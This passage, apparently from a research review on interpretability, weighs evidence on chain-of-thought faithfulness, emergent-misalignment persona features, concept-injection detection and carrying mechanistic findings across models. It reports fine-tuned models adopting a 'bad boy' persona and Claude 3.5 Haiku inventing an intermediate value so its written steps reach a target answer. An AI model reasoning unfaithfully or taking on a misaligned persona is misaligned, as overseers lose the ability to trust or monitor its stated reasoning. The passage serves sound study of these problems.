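A model's written reasoning sometimes shows what is driving its answers. After Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini to write insecure code, its reasoning occasionally mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. But Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a target answer and made up an intermediate value so that its written steps would reach it. In the Dallas example, the model did not write down any steps.

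Both studies checked written reasoning against the training reward or internal features. This is more informative than judging whether the text sounds plausible, but it works only when researchers already know something about the true cause. A measured rate of honest reasoning may therefore not apply to influences that nobody planted or suspected.

An obvious experiment is to delete or alter the model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes, but either result is confounded. The answer may change because the model is reacting to strange text. If it stays the same, the reasoning may have played no role, or the model may be able to repeat the same steps internally.

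The role of written reasoning also depends on how difficult the task is for the model. A model that can do only two steps internally has to write down most of a ten-step calculation, so the text is part of the computation. A successor that can do all ten steps internally no longer needs the text, which may become a summary or an invented account that ends at the right answer. A claim about written reasoning could therefore be true of the first model but not of its successor.

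A regime shift of this kind is plausible, because better pretraining may let a model do more reasoning steps internally. Model size need not be the only cause, since more text and better methods also improve pretraining. A model that can reason silently may not do so on every task. Still, evidence that an older model's written reasoning was informative is a weak reason to trust the written reasoning of a newer one.

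### Carrying a finding from one model to another

Two models rarely have the same mechanism in every respect. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond across models. Their components can have the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations. Induction heads correspond well in the first four ways. They appear in models of many sizes, early in training and at similar relative depths, and they always work with a head that identifies the previous token.

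Trott examined when and where Pythia transformers develop heads that attend from each token to the one before it. The models had 14, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. In nearly all of them, these heads developed after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or 4 depending on the seed, and their positions agreed little between sizes.

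Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Some of that may be an estimator artifact, because Trott used the highest score of any head in each model, and larger models have more heads to choose from. All the models learned from the same data, so the consistent timing may not carry over to other model families. The test measured where heads attend, without checking what they contribute to predictions.

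By this scheme, the evidence on persona features is mostly about function. Steering has similar effects in GPT-4o and the four open models, which is a good reason to look for such features in a new model, but not to expect them at the same layer or with the same strength. Detection of injected concepts is also similar in function across models, but differs in position. Injections into Opus worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the rate of correctly named concepts peaked in the last third of Qwen3 and the first third of Llama.

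The best way to justify extending a claim to a new model is to repeat the intervention, with its controls, in that model. If that is impossible, several kinds of correspondence between the original model and the new one are better evidence than one, especially if they also hold in models between the two in size and training.

Trott accepts that a claim about one named model, tested on that model, can be true even if it doesn't hold for other models. If Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step in answering "Austin", that is true whether or not Llama does the same. Many safety decisions also concern a single deployed model. But such a claim may still depend on particular prompts, a flawed measurement or a confounded intervention, and it becomes less useful as soon as the developer replaces the model. Trott quotes Olah and colleagues, who noted in an earlier paper that researchers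 limited to a few important models would have to "hope they stop changing every year".

In the table, high exposure means that the problem could plausibly overturn the claim or sharply narrow it, given the evidence so far.

| Claim | Setting dependence | Estimator artifact | Confounded intervention | Regime shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku uses unwritten intermediate steps on some prompts | Low for the published prompts, high beyond them | Moderate: the graph depends on the transcoder | Moderate: groups of features, at the most effective layer | Irrelevant to Haiku, unknown for newer models |
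| Persona features control emergent misalignment | Moderate: five models, but mostly synthetic training data | Low: the effects are large compared with grading error | Low for the effect of steering, moderate for the role in fine-tuning | Moderate: the open models have at most 27 billion parameters |
| Some models detect that a concept was injected | High: depends on prompt and layer | Moderate: few trials without injection, only coherent answers | Moderate: injection also causes false "yes" answers | Moderate: post-training changes the result |
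| Some models recognize which concept it was | High: depends on prompt and layer | Moderate: only coherent answers | High: the injection itself promotes the concept's name | Unknown |
| Written reasoning reflects the computation | High: depends on the difficulty of the task | Moderate: tests need a known cause | Moderate: altering the text also changes the input | High: better pretraining may make the text less necessary |
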